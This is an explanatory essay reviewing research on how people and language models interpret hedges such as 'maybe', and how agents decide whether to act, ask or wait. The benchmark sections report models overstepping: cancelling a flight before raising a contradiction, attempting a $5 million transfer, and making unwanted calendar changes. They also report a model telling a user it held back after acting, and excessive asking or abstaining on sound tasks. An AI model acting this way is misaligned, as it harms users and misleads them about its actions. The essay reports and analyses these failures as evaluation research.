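People use polite words to attack, but also to refuse, to ask for things and to avoid promising anything. They often do this with hedges such as "maybe" and "might", which are easy to mistake for statements of probability.

### Four jobs for a hedge

A speaker can use a hedge to express real doubt ("It might rain"), soften a request ("Maybe you could turn that down"), decline politely ("I might be a bit busy that week"), or suggest a plan without committing to it ("We could maybe go to Lisbon in May"). Anyone who estimates a probability from the hedge word alone is assuming that the speaker is expressing doubt.

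*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews why people hedge. They hedge more with someone of higher status, such as a manager, and when the consequences are serious. They also hedge to protect themselves, since a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong loses credibility. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) cites a count in which speakers of American English used 787 probability terms per 20,000 words, 39% of them to manage face rather than to convey how likely something was.

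Suppose an agent manages a couple's calendar, email and savings, and reads a message from the wife to her husband: "Maybe we should get a divorce." The table shows possible meanings and what a hasty agent might do if it settled on each one.

| Job of "maybe" | What she means | What a hasty agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Report doubt | She can't tell whether the marriage will last | Books a marriage counsellor |
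| Soften a request | She has decided and is putting it gently | Hires a lawyer and divides the savings |
| Decline | He has just suggested more counselling, and she is saying no | Cancels the remaining sessions |
| Float a plan | She wants to see how he takes the idea | Presses him for an answer |

She could also be joking, perhaps because they have spent two hours assembling a wardrobe. The agent could do great harm by dividing the savings, and even involving the counsellor would be intrusive, since nobody asked it for anything.

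"I might be able to make Friday", sent in reply to a dinner invitation, has less at stake but is just as ambiguous.

| Job of "might" | What the guest means | What a hasty agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Report doubt | She is waiting to hear about her shift | Messages her every day for news |
| Soften a request | She would prefer another day | Moves the dinner to Saturday |
| Decline | She doesn't want to come | Gives her place to someone else |
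| Float a plan | She would like to come but isn't promising | Confirms her and pays a deposit |

Here the agent can keep a place for the guest without paying for it, which suits all four readings. It may need to ask her before the restaurant requires final numbers, but "Are you coming, yes or no?" would force her, if she was declining politely, to give the blunt refusal she had avoided.

### How people turn hedges into numbers

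Psychologists have been asking people to put percentages on these words since the 1960s. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and averaged the answers for 35 expressions. The averages rose fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. Hardly anyone can mean a 7% chance by "impossible", so these averages are probably a poor guide to what any one speaker means.

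People disagree a lot about what expressions such as "likely" and "possible" mean. For 29 of the 35 expressions, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. In one study that Vogel and colleagues cite, people's figures for "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. Ulmer and colleagues give a range of 17% to 89% for "possible". Official scales differ too. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the UN's climate panel and 60–90% to NATO.

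Context can matter even more. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed studies of how patients and other lay people understand medical risks. The average probability people assigned to "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% between studies, and to "common" from 34% to 71%. European guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. Lay people took the word to mean about 10% overall, at least a hundred times higher.

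Individuals are more consistent. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews in which each person interpreted a word in much the same way each time, although other studies dispute this because context can change the interpretation. If Tom has turned up nine times out of ten after writing "probably", an agent that knows this can use that figure instead of the general average. The average is a poor substitute because most of the studies behind Vogel and colleagues' figures presented the words without context or in a medical context.

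### When the news is bad

People take a word like "possibly" to mean a higher probability when the event is more serious. Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested why. They asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and saying the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each figure from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then chose whether the doctor had said "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact. The table shows the average best-matching probability.

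| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought the doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| People who thought the doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |

Within each of the first two rows, severity made little difference. Severity mainly changed how many people thought the doctor was softening bad news. If only 17% had thought so about deafness, its overall average would have been about 58%, almost the same as for insomnia. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave them almost the same probability.

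This fits the idea that hearers first decide what the hedge is for and then estimate the probability. But the researchers didn't control what purpose people saw in the hedge, and they asked about tact only after the ratings. Some participants may have first decided, for other reasons, that deafness was probable and then concluded that the doctor must have been tactful.

It is also unclear whether speakers behave as these hearers expect. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* points out that almost all earlier research had looked at hearers. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty*, people wrote letters giving someone a diagnosis. They didn't use more explicit hedges, such as "possibly" or "maybe", when the news was more threatening. They softened it in other ways, and a second group of raters didn't think this changed the meaning. The result for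 explicit hedges conflicts with the research in Ulmer and colleagues' review, in which speakers hedged more about serious consequences.

The disagreement matters for an agent that learns from human readers how to interpret hedges. Such an agent might take "Maybe we should get a divorce" as 70% certain because divorce is serious, and also lower its threshold for acting because missing a real divorce would be harmful. It would then count the seriousness twice. The higher probability is justified only if people say "maybe" out of tact more often when the subject is serious.

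### How models read the same words

*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that hedges such as "maybe" had very little influence on two early language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although further training on examples soon fixed this.

At least one newer model puts hedges in the right order. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 4 Maverick 7,800 sentences such as "Olga believes it is possible that their boss owns a blue car," made by combining 30 names, 13 hedges and 20 everyday statements. The model estimated the probability of each statement from the named person's point of view, and its estimates rose as the hedges became more confident. The researchers were checking whether the model could judge other models' answers, and they didn't compare its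 estimates with people's.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) made that comparison in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asking 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions into numbers, ten times each. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave slightly higher figures. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading, since some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others about an even chance. In the basic test, several of the larger models gave nearly the same number every time. An agent built on one of them could read "possible" as an even chance and miss that the sender may have meant "don't count on it".

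*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could work out how sure another person was about a statement. Seven of ten models gave numerical estimates similar to people's. But the models' own knowledge of whether the statement was true affected their answers far more than it affected people's.

An agent could make the same mistake with the dinner guest. If it has seen from her calendar that she is free on Friday, it may think she is more certain about coming than she is. Her free evening is good evidence that she *could* come, but if she still writes "I might be able to make Friday", a polite refusal becomes more plausible.

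### The "very likely" study

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between models and people in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They took human figures for 115 expressions from earlier studies, averaging 336 ratings per expression. They then had models answer questions and use such expressions to show how sure they were. For each expression, they calculated the number that best predicted whether the model's answer was correct. The table compares some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions.

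| Expression | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Reasonable to assume | 0.605 | 0.355 |

The gap of about 50 percentage points for "very likely" is based on how often GPT-4o was right when it used the phrase itself. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o would misread a friend who wrote "I'm very likely coming." Petridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and other models what the words meant, and most of the models stayed close to the human figures. A model can understand "very likely" and still use it for answers that are usually wrong.

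Some of the figures are also hard to believe. The 0.000 for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word. "Very likely", "reasonable to assume" and "can" all score 0.355. Duan and colleagues fitted the numbers using 300 questions from each dataset, so they probably had few examples of the rarer expressions. The study gives good reason not to take a model's "very likely" as 85%, but little evidence about how an agent reads other people's messages.

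### A benchmark with the disagreements removed

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) studied whole answers rather than single words. They had four models write uncertain answers to factual questions, selected 10,000 of them, and asked five people to rate how confident each sounded, from 0 to 100. They then tested how closely models could match the average human rating. GPT-5's typical error (root mean square) was about 14 points. A small model trained on human ratings had an error of about 7 points and used very little computing power.

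An agent's designers could use a small model like this to flag tentative wording with little compute, but the benchmark makes hedges look easier to interpret than they are. The researchers discarded any rating too far from the reliable raters' average for that level of confidence, which removed about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings. They then kept only the 1,622 answers with at least three ratings left. This filtering removed careless ratings but also, as in DRInQ, sincere disagreement about what the words meant. About 60% of the remaining answers were meant to show moderate confidence, so a model could do fairly well by always guessing near the middle.

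### Indirect answers to yes-or-no questions

Hedged replies to invitations are one kind of indirect answer. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (Winkler, Blaschke and Plank, 2026) cites a finding that 77% of five-minute phone calls contained at least one indirect answer. In 2020, Louis and colleagues built Circa, an early large collection of indirect answers, by asking many people online to write them.

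Winkler and colleagues took 438 questions and answers from film and television subtitles and sorted the answers into six types. If the question is "You hungry?", the answer "Just black coffee for me" counts as a no. If it is "Will you be home tonight?", the answer "I will be if you want me to be" is a conditional yes. The other types are a clear or weak yes, an answer between yes and no, a remark that doesn't answer the question, and an answer that needs more context.

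Two experts who labelled 100 of the English pairs agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.53. Circa's labellers reached a similar 0.61 on a related measure. Most of the experts' agreement was on clear yes and no answers, and kappa rose to 0.70 when the researchers considered only those two labels. Cao and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash misread a third of indirect answers, and some of those may be answers that people would also dispute. That probably doesn't explain all the errors, though, because people agree fairly well on plain yes and no answers.

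The older models that Winkler and colleagues trained for the task did badly even in English. Winkler and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write and label its own questions and answers. A person checked 100 of these in each language and found that the labels were right for 65% in English, 55% in Bavarian and 45% in German. Because these models are small or old, the results are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of how well the agents of late 2026 perform.

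The definition of "yes" is a bigger problem for scheduling agents because it includes weak forms such as "maybe yes". "I might be able to make Friday" could therefore get the same label as "I'll be there at seven." That is reasonable for judging which way an answer leans, but an agent that trained on these labels and booked a table after every yes would learn to ignore hesitation, which is what it most needs to notice.

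### Refusals, plans and promises

None of these tests asks whether a hedged reply was a polite refusal, and a table of percentages can't settle it. Suppose a host thinks that a guest is 60% likely to come. A guest who is coming would write "I might be able to make Friday" only 10% of the time, because most people who can come simply say yes. One who isn't coming would write it 30% of the time, to avoid saying no. The chance that she will come is then

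(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 33%.

But if she is a nurse who won't get her rota until Thursday, she would write the same thing whether or not she ends up coming. The host learns nothing new from the message, so the chance that she comes stays at 60%. The agent needs to know why this guest would avoid a plain yes, which depends on her job, her manners and how she feels about the host.

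Telling a plan from a promise is a similar problem. "I'll send the report tonight" commits the sender, "I'll try to send it tonight" commits her to less, and "I was thinking of sending it tonight" barely commits her. *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication* lists leaving oneself a loophole among the reasons for saying "not happy" instead of "sad", and people may hedge about their plans for the same reason. If an agent treats either hedged message as a promise and tells a client to expect the report by morning, it removes the loophole, and the sender may look unreliable for missing a deadline she never accepted. Horvitz's LookOut estimated whether its user wanted to schedule something, but a user can want a meeting in the calendar before anyone has agreed to it.

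Most research on models and hedges aims to help people decide how far to trust a model's answers. Ulmer and colleagues found 53 papers since 2022 on how language models express their own confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models describe simulated forecasts with phrases such as "very likely". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same forecast, but their phrases often didn't fit the probabilities. This matters if a chatbot is explaining a patient's cancer risk, but the study covers the model's own hedges, not how it reads someone else's. Belem and colleagues' test and the sentences about Olga do involve another person's uncertainty, but only about whether a statement is true. Olga is unsure of facts such as the colour of her boss's car, which she has no reason to be tactful about.

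There is good evidence that recent models can estimate roughly how confident a hedge sounds, but much less evidence that they can tell what purpose it serves in a message between two people. Whether an agent then turns someone's hesitation into a tool call is a separate question. As with banter, a better test would use real messages from consenting users, but here researchers would ask the senders what they meant. Invitations would be a good place to start, because researchers could also check who turned up. Attendance alone wouldn't be enough, since a guest who never meant to come and one who wanted to but couldn't swap a shift would both be absent.

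## Experiments in which models must act, ask or wait

When a guest writes "I might be able to make Friday", an agent has to decide what the message means and what to do about it. Most of the tests described so far end once a model has chosen a meaning. Researchers have also put models into games and simulated offices where they can act, ask or wait, and recorded what they do.

### Two speakers who leave things out

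*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called Build What I Mean, in which a model follows written instructions for stacking coloured blocks on a grid. Two invented speakers, Pia and Lisa, each give 20 instructions; 8 are complete and 12 leave out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker asks for a stack of three green blocks and then for a yellow stack beside it, without saying how tall to make it. The natural guess is three blocks, to match the green stack.

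Filling the gap from context in this way is always right with Pia, but with Lisa it is right for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions. The model sees the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn how far to trust each speaker. Friends differ in the same way. One who writes "Book that restaurant again" always means last week's place, while another may mean somewhere they went in March.

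A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model may ask one question per instruction, which loses 5 points and always gets a correct answer. If *p* is the chance that the guess from context is right, guessing earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points on average. Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, provided the model then builds correctly. The model should therefore ask when 20*p* − 10 is less than 5, which happens when *p* is below 75%. As with Peter's message, the threshold depends on the penalty for asking. If the penalty were only 1 point, the model should ask whenever *p* is below 95%.

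The best policy is therefore to ask Lisa about all 12 of her omissions and never to ask Pia. The table compares this policy with what three models did in an average game of 40 instructions. The points are calculated from Bila and colleagues' figures, and the last three rows assume no building mistakes.

| Player | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
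| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Never asks, always follows context | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every omission | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT-5.1 almost never asked, while Gemini asked both speakers about almost everything. Gemini was much more accurate, but it wasted points on questions to Pia and scored lower than GPT-5.1 overall. All three models scored lower than a player who never asked and always followed the context.

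Some of that shortfall is unrelated to interpretation. Gemini asked about nearly every omission and still got about 6 in 40 structures wrong, so most of its errors must have been building mistakes. The sample is also small, as the three models asked 168 questions in total, or only four games each.

In a separate experiment, Bila and colleagues removed the questions and had the models rate their certainty from 1 to 4 after each structure. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was about 3.4 with Pia and 2.8 with Lisa. Gemini's rating was about 0.3 lower with Lisa, and Claude's only 0.1 lower. On complete instructions, all three rated their certainty high with both speakers, so GPT-5.1 and Gemini had correctly identified Lisa's omissions as the problem.

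GPT-5.1 was therefore the best of the three at detecting that Lisa was unreliable, yet it asked her no questions in the four games where it could. A confidence rating of 2.8 out of 4 doesn't translate into a percentage, so GPT-5.1 may still have overestimated its accuracy. If it estimated that its guesses about Lisa were 80% likely to be right, when the true figure was 33%, not asking was sensible given that estimate. Either way, an agent's designers can't assume that lower stated confidence will lead to more questions.

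The models' comments suggest another reason. When Bila and colleagues asked them to compare the speakers, the models replied that Lisa left out more information, although both speakers left out the same amount. A model that judges the speakers this way has a reason to ask whenever a detail is missing, but none to treat the same omission differently depending on who wrote it. This may be why Gemini and Claude questioned Pia almost as often as Lisa.

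People did somewhat better. In an earlier study with the same instructions, about half the participants typed at least one question, although nobody answered and they gained nothing by asking. These 40 people asked questions about 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, a difference of about two questions per 20 instructions, compared with one for Claude. The other half asked nothing, like GPT-5.1 with Lisa.

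### Seeing the problem and carrying on

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap with trivia questions. They took 1,000 questions from an existing collection, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When they asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, most recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they just put the questions to the models, the models nearly always answered, and clarifying questions appeared in at most about 5% of replies, even when the question was ambiguous.

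Some of these results may not show that the models knew a question was ambiguous, because most models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones and tended to call both ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and spotted at most 27% of the ambiguous questions. All ten models are now old, the newest being GPT-4.1. Not asking isn't always a fault either, because a model that names all three actresses has served the user well.

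More worrying for agents, the models asked even less when Su and Cardie gave them relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages made the answers more accurate but generally didn't help the models recognise ambiguity. An agent that has searched someone's inbox and calendar also has plenty of relevant text, and it might treat that text as enough information even when none of it settles what the sender meant.

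*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would abstain, by refusing or by asking first, when something was wrong with a task. All the tasks ran in simulated systems, where a wrong step could cancel a flight or transfer money.

An agent that refused everything would get full marks on a test made up only of faulty tasks, so Liu and colleagues generated 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair use the same system and nearly the same request, but one contains a single deliberate fault, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a record that contradicts another. An agent passes a pair only if it does the sound task and abstains from the faulty one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acted at random with probability *a* would pass *a* × (1 − *a*) of the pairs, or at most 25%.

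| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Passes both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The best model passed 59.5% of the pairs. Multiplying Gemini 3.1 Pro's first two figures gives 59%, almost exactly its score on pairs, as we would expect if its ability to do a task were unrelated to its ability to notice a reason not to. Liu and colleagues checked this pair by pair for all 17 models and found a correlation close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative.

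The two leading models score almost the same, but they suit different jobs. Suppose that acting wrongly is nine times as bad as failing to carry out a sound request. If half of all requests are faulty, Claude Opus 4.7 does less harm because it abstains more reliably. If only 5% are faulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro does less harm because Claude fails to carry out so many sound requests. A score on pairs shows whether a model can tell the two situations apart, but a designer choosing between models also needs to know how often requests are faulty and how bad each kind of error is.

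The most serious failures came from doing things in the wrong order. In one task, a user asks the model to cancel and rebook a flight, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left the traveller without a seat. In 2.6% of the faulty tasks, models took the critical step and then told the user they had held back. GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of the faulty tasks that involved changing something. In another 17.8%, the model took no critical step but neither refused nor asked, so the user wouldn't have known why nothing had happened.

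When the reason to stop emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the relevant information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. Decision theory recommends more caution before a step that the agent can't undo, but the models refused or asked about as often in faulty tasks that involved changing something (63%) as in those that only required a report (62%).

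Language models wrote the tasks and another model judged the replies, though three people checked 100 pairs and each found at least 94 of them well designed. Each model attempted each task only once. Models newer than those tested may do better, but the newer models in the test didn't always improve on older ones. Recent Claude and Gemini models abstained more reliably than their predecessors, while recent GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining.

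### Asking when there is no need

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* also tested whether models follow its rule that an agent can act when one action suits every acceptable reading. Li and colleagues wrote 4,320 puzzles about problems such as scheduling meetings and choosing flats. Suppose three friends are choosing a flat, and one of them, Maya, hasn't said whether she cares more about a balcony or a short commute. The agent can choose a flat without asking her if it has both and meets everyone else's requirements, but it has to ask if the flat with the balcony is an hour away. Half of the puzzles can be solved with the information given, and the rest require a question or a change to the requirements.

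GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 were very good at recognising when they needed to ask or propose a change, but much worse at recognising when they could solve a puzzle straight away. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 92.6% of the puzzles. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on puzzles it could have solved straight away. It got 14% of these wrong, compared with under 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on solvable puzzles. It got 22% of these wrong, compared with about 4% of the others.

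This is the opposite of what Su and Cardie found, and of what GPT-5.1 did in the block game. The models are newer, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also encourage different behaviour. Su and Cardie's models were expected to answer a question, and Liu and colleagues' models to carry out an instruction. Li and colleagues listed asking as one of the permitted answers, with no penalty. Bila and colleagues saw how much a penalty matters when they piloted their game without one. The models asked about nearly every omission, and the researchers added the 5-point penalty because they couldn't tell real uncertainty from habit.

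The form in which a model must answer also changes its decision. Li and colleagues gave three models the same puzzles in three ways: with the original instructions, with an exact description of what an answer must contain, and with that description plus a request to write out evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The table shows how often each model chose correctly in both puzzles of a matched pair, only one of which needed a question or a change.

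| Model | Original instructions | Exact description | Description and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |

In another comparison, reminding the models when to ask or propose a change made little difference. The request for evidence may have worked better because it led the models to check whether the missing fact mattered. For a message like "Great job", the agent could write down the best response to a sincere sender and to a sarcastic one before deciding whether to ask.

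A model doesn't seem to have one fixed tendency to ask too much or too little. If a designer tells every agent to ask more because GPT-5.1 stayed silent with Lisa, Gemini will keep asking Pia too many questions and GPT-6 Astra may ask Maya about balconies even more often. These experiments also didn't measure the harm done by repeated questions. Someone who has approved 40 needless requests in a week may approve the next one, to cancel a flight, without reading it.

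### Acting on overheard hesitation

Unlike those models, an agent that listens to a conversation or reads a group chat usually has no task, and most of the time it should do nothing. *From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) introduced ProVoice-Bench, which tests voice agents on 1,182 recordings. In one of its four parts, the agent overhears speech and must infer what the user wants from signs such as hesitation or plans that come up in conversation. It should then propose an action and ask the user to confirm it. If a woman says to a friend, "I really should see the dentist... Thursday, maybe?", the agent might offer to book an appointment. In other recordings, the agent has nothing to do.

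The table shows how often three models offered help when they should have and when they shouldn't, with and without step-by-step reasoning. A model should offer help in about half the test recordings. The last column shows what share of its offers would be right if help were called for in only 1 conversation in 20. That rate is invented, but it is closer to ordinary life.

| Model | Offers help when needed | False alarms | Offers that would be right |
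|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio | 85% | 29% | 13% |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 84% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 75% | 20% | 17% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 58% | 3% | 52% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | almost 100% | 93% | 5% |
| Step-Audio-R1, reasoning | 92% | 27% | 15% |

Without reasoning, Step-Audio-R1 offered help almost every time anyone spoke, so its near-perfect record of noticing real needs doesn't show that it can tell when help is needed. An always-act policy fails *AgentAbstain* because it doesn't distinguish between cases either. Reasoning reduced false alarms in all three models, but it also made Qwen3-Omni miss many more real needs. If missing a chance to book a dentist is a minor nuisance, Qwen3-Omni is clearly a better companion with reasoning, though about half its offers would still be unwanted.

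The models tested are small and openly available, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. The speech is synthetic, and the scenes were written by a language model told to make them unambiguous. A speaker who hesitates in this test is usually showing that she would like help, so false-alarm rates could be much higher on recordings that included polite refusals or people thinking aloud.

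*ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) comes closer to the problem of tentative plans. It had agents keep a user's timetable up to date by reading invented text-message chats in which people negotiate, change their minds and leave details for later. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the timetable in more than 90% of the cases where it should have left it alone, but missed only 22% of the cases where a change was needed. Prompting it to consider first whether it needed to respond reduced the rate of unneeded changes to about 41%. GPT-5.1 got a user's whole timetable right in only 26.7% of cases.

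Cancellations were especially hard because people often don't state them outright. When DeepSeek-V3.2 deleted an event, it was right only 38% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-5.1. The models also made more unjustified changes when the chats included plans that fell through. We would expect this from an agent that took "We could maybe go to Lisbon in May" as a booking. But the researchers used an exact answer for every event, so an agent that wrote "Lisbon, not yet agreed" could not have shown that it had understood.

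More recent models also tend to do too much. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people judged 8,000 responses from ten models that monitored invented users' email, chats and calendars. The models could do nothing, send the user a reminder, prepare an action or carry it out. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced an acceptable response 73% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 70%. Of the rejected responses, 61% came too early or went too far.

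The judges could also approve of a model doing nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 30% of cases, usually with the judges' approval. Qwen3.8-27B did nothing in only 0.4% of cases. It therefore never failed to help when it should have, but the judges accepted only 55% of its responses. One person judged each response, and Pei and colleagues point out that the judges had similar backgrounds, so other users might find different responses acceptable.

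In one of the family scenes, the user had authorised a message that said only "kitchen sneakers", and both models had read this restriction. Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly those words, and the judge accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the judge ruled that it had gone too far. Claude's version may well have been easier to understand, but people sometimes keep a message short so that not everyone will understand it.

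An agent can also understand a message and still do something the user doesn't want. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, includes the text "Hi, this is Bob, my new number". The right response was not to save the number, even though saving it would be a reasonable guess, because the user had no habit of letting the assistant update contacts.

### How much of this applies to jokes

Most of these experiments involve missing details, conflicting facts or unstated needs, and hardly any involve sarcasm or banter. A model can detect a missing detail from the instruction itself, such as the height in "build a yellow stack". But if someone in a group chat writes "That's it, cancel the whole trip", the instruction is complete, so a model that asks only about missing details would not ask whether the sender was joking. If it had access to the bookings, it could cancel them at once.

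Irony more closely resembles a conflict between facts, since the words often clash with the situation. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category in *AgentAbstain*, where models passed only 28% of the pairs on average. But those conflicts are between two records, such as a file dated 2024 and a register that lists it under 2025. Both records are meant to be true, so an agent can report that they conflict. With irony, the agent has to recognise that the speaker never meant the words to be true. The 28% pass rate is therefore a reason for concern, but it doesn't estimate how often an agent would act on a joke.

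The general patterns probably apply to sarcasm and jokes better than the numbers do. There is no obvious reason why a model that cancels a flight before checking the rebooking would be more likely to wait after a sarcastic "cancel it, then". The gap between how confident models are and how often they ask could be wider with jokes, because asking "Are you serious?" is more awkward than asking for the height of a stack. But the tests of sarcasm suggest that recent models recognise many jokes easily, and a model that is sure something is a joke doesn't need to ask.

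Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *IntenTest*, came close to testing how a speaker's manner affects an agent's actions. They had a language model reword requests to tool-using agents without changing what the user wanted, for instance by making the user hesitate between two options before choosing one. With five rewordings of each kind of request, most of the small models they tested made at least one error in well over half of the kinds. The agents also filled in details that the user had left out. When a user asked for a guest to have access to a smart lock "tomorrow", an agent gave the guest access for the whole day instead of asking when. The method would work just as well on current models.

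### A test for jokes and banter

Feng and colleagues varied the wording without changing the intention, so the right action stayed the same. A test for jokes would need to keep the wording and change the situation, as DRInQ does, so that the right action changes too. Unlike DRInQ, it would give the model real tools instead of a list of meanings. No such test seems to exist for sarcasm or banter.

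In one test, four friends plan a holiday in a group chat with an agent that can cancel their bookings. Dan writes, "That's it, cancel the whole trip." The test has three versions of the conversation before his message.

| What happened just before | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Priya admitted that she has never seen *Jaws* | Nothing |
| A volcano closed the airport, and everyone agreed to take the refund, which expires at midnight | Cancel |
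| One friend dropped out, and the others have gone quiet | Ask |

The third version is needed to catch an agent that asks about everything, which a pair would miss unless each question carried a penalty. To pass a set, an agent has to get all three versions right, so one that always cancels, always waits or always asks would score zero. An agent that chose among the three actions at random, without reading the chat, could pass at most 1 set in 27, or about 4%. With 200 sets, a score of around 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

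The correct answers should come from the people in the chat. Dan knows whether he was joking, and his friends know whether they would have wanted the agent to step in. Researchers could collect these judgements as in *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), where groups of students and colleagues chatted freely about a research topic or a trip and marked when an agent should have contributed. Participants didn't have to agree, and the researchers kept their differences. Real chats don't come in three matched versions, so researchers would have to take a real remark, change what came before it and have the same group judge the new versions. They could also ask Dan whether he would have written those words in each situation, and drop the more far-fetched sets.

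The agent should also be able to wait for the next few messages, since "haha, fine, we'll watch it on the plane" would settle the matter without inconveniencing anyone. In some sets, the deadline should be too close for that. The researchers would need to publish a loss for each error, with a lost holiday counting for more than an unnecessary question, and report wrongful cancellations separately. In separate runs, they could ask the model for the percentage probability that Dan meant it. They could compare this directly with the threshold for cancelling, unlike the ratings from 1 to 4 in the block game, and see whether a bad decision came from a bad estimate or from ignoring a good one.

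## Measuring and improving confidence in a reading

Researchers can check an agent's percentages only over many messages, by comparing them with how often the agent was right. If an agent puts the chance that Dan really wants to cancel the trip at 90%, his answer can't show whether 90% was right, because he either meant it or he didn't. Ratings from 1 to 4, like those in the block game, aren't precise enough for this comparison.

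### Scoring ten guesses

Suppose an agent estimates the probability that each of ten messages is sarcastic, and the senders then reveal what they meant. The last column is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting sarcastic as 1 and sincere as 0.

| Message | Estimated probability of sarcasm | What the sender meant | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, the printer's jammed again" | 0.9 | Sarcastic | 0.01 |
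| "I just love 6 a.m. meetings" | 0.9 | Sarcastic | 0.01 |
| "Lovely, more rain" | 0.9 | Sarcastic | 0.01 |
| "Thanks so much for eating my lunch" | 0.9 | Sarcastic | 0.01 |
| "I love tax season", from an accountant | 0.9 | Sincere | 0.81 |
| "Nice haircut" | 0.6 | Sarcastic | 0.16 |
| "Good for you" | 0.6 | Sarcastic | 0.16 |
| "You're so organised" | 0.6 | Sincere | 0.36 |
| "Take your time" | 0.6 | Sincere | 0.36 |
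| "That was quite a speech" | 0.6 | Sincere | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts messages with similar estimates into groups and compares each group's average estimate with the share that really were sarcastic. Of the five messages at 0.9, four (80%) were sarcastic, which is a gap of 0.1. Of the five at 0.6, two (40%) were sarcastic, which is a gap of 0.2. Each gap counts in proportion to the size of its group, so

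ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared error, which here is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

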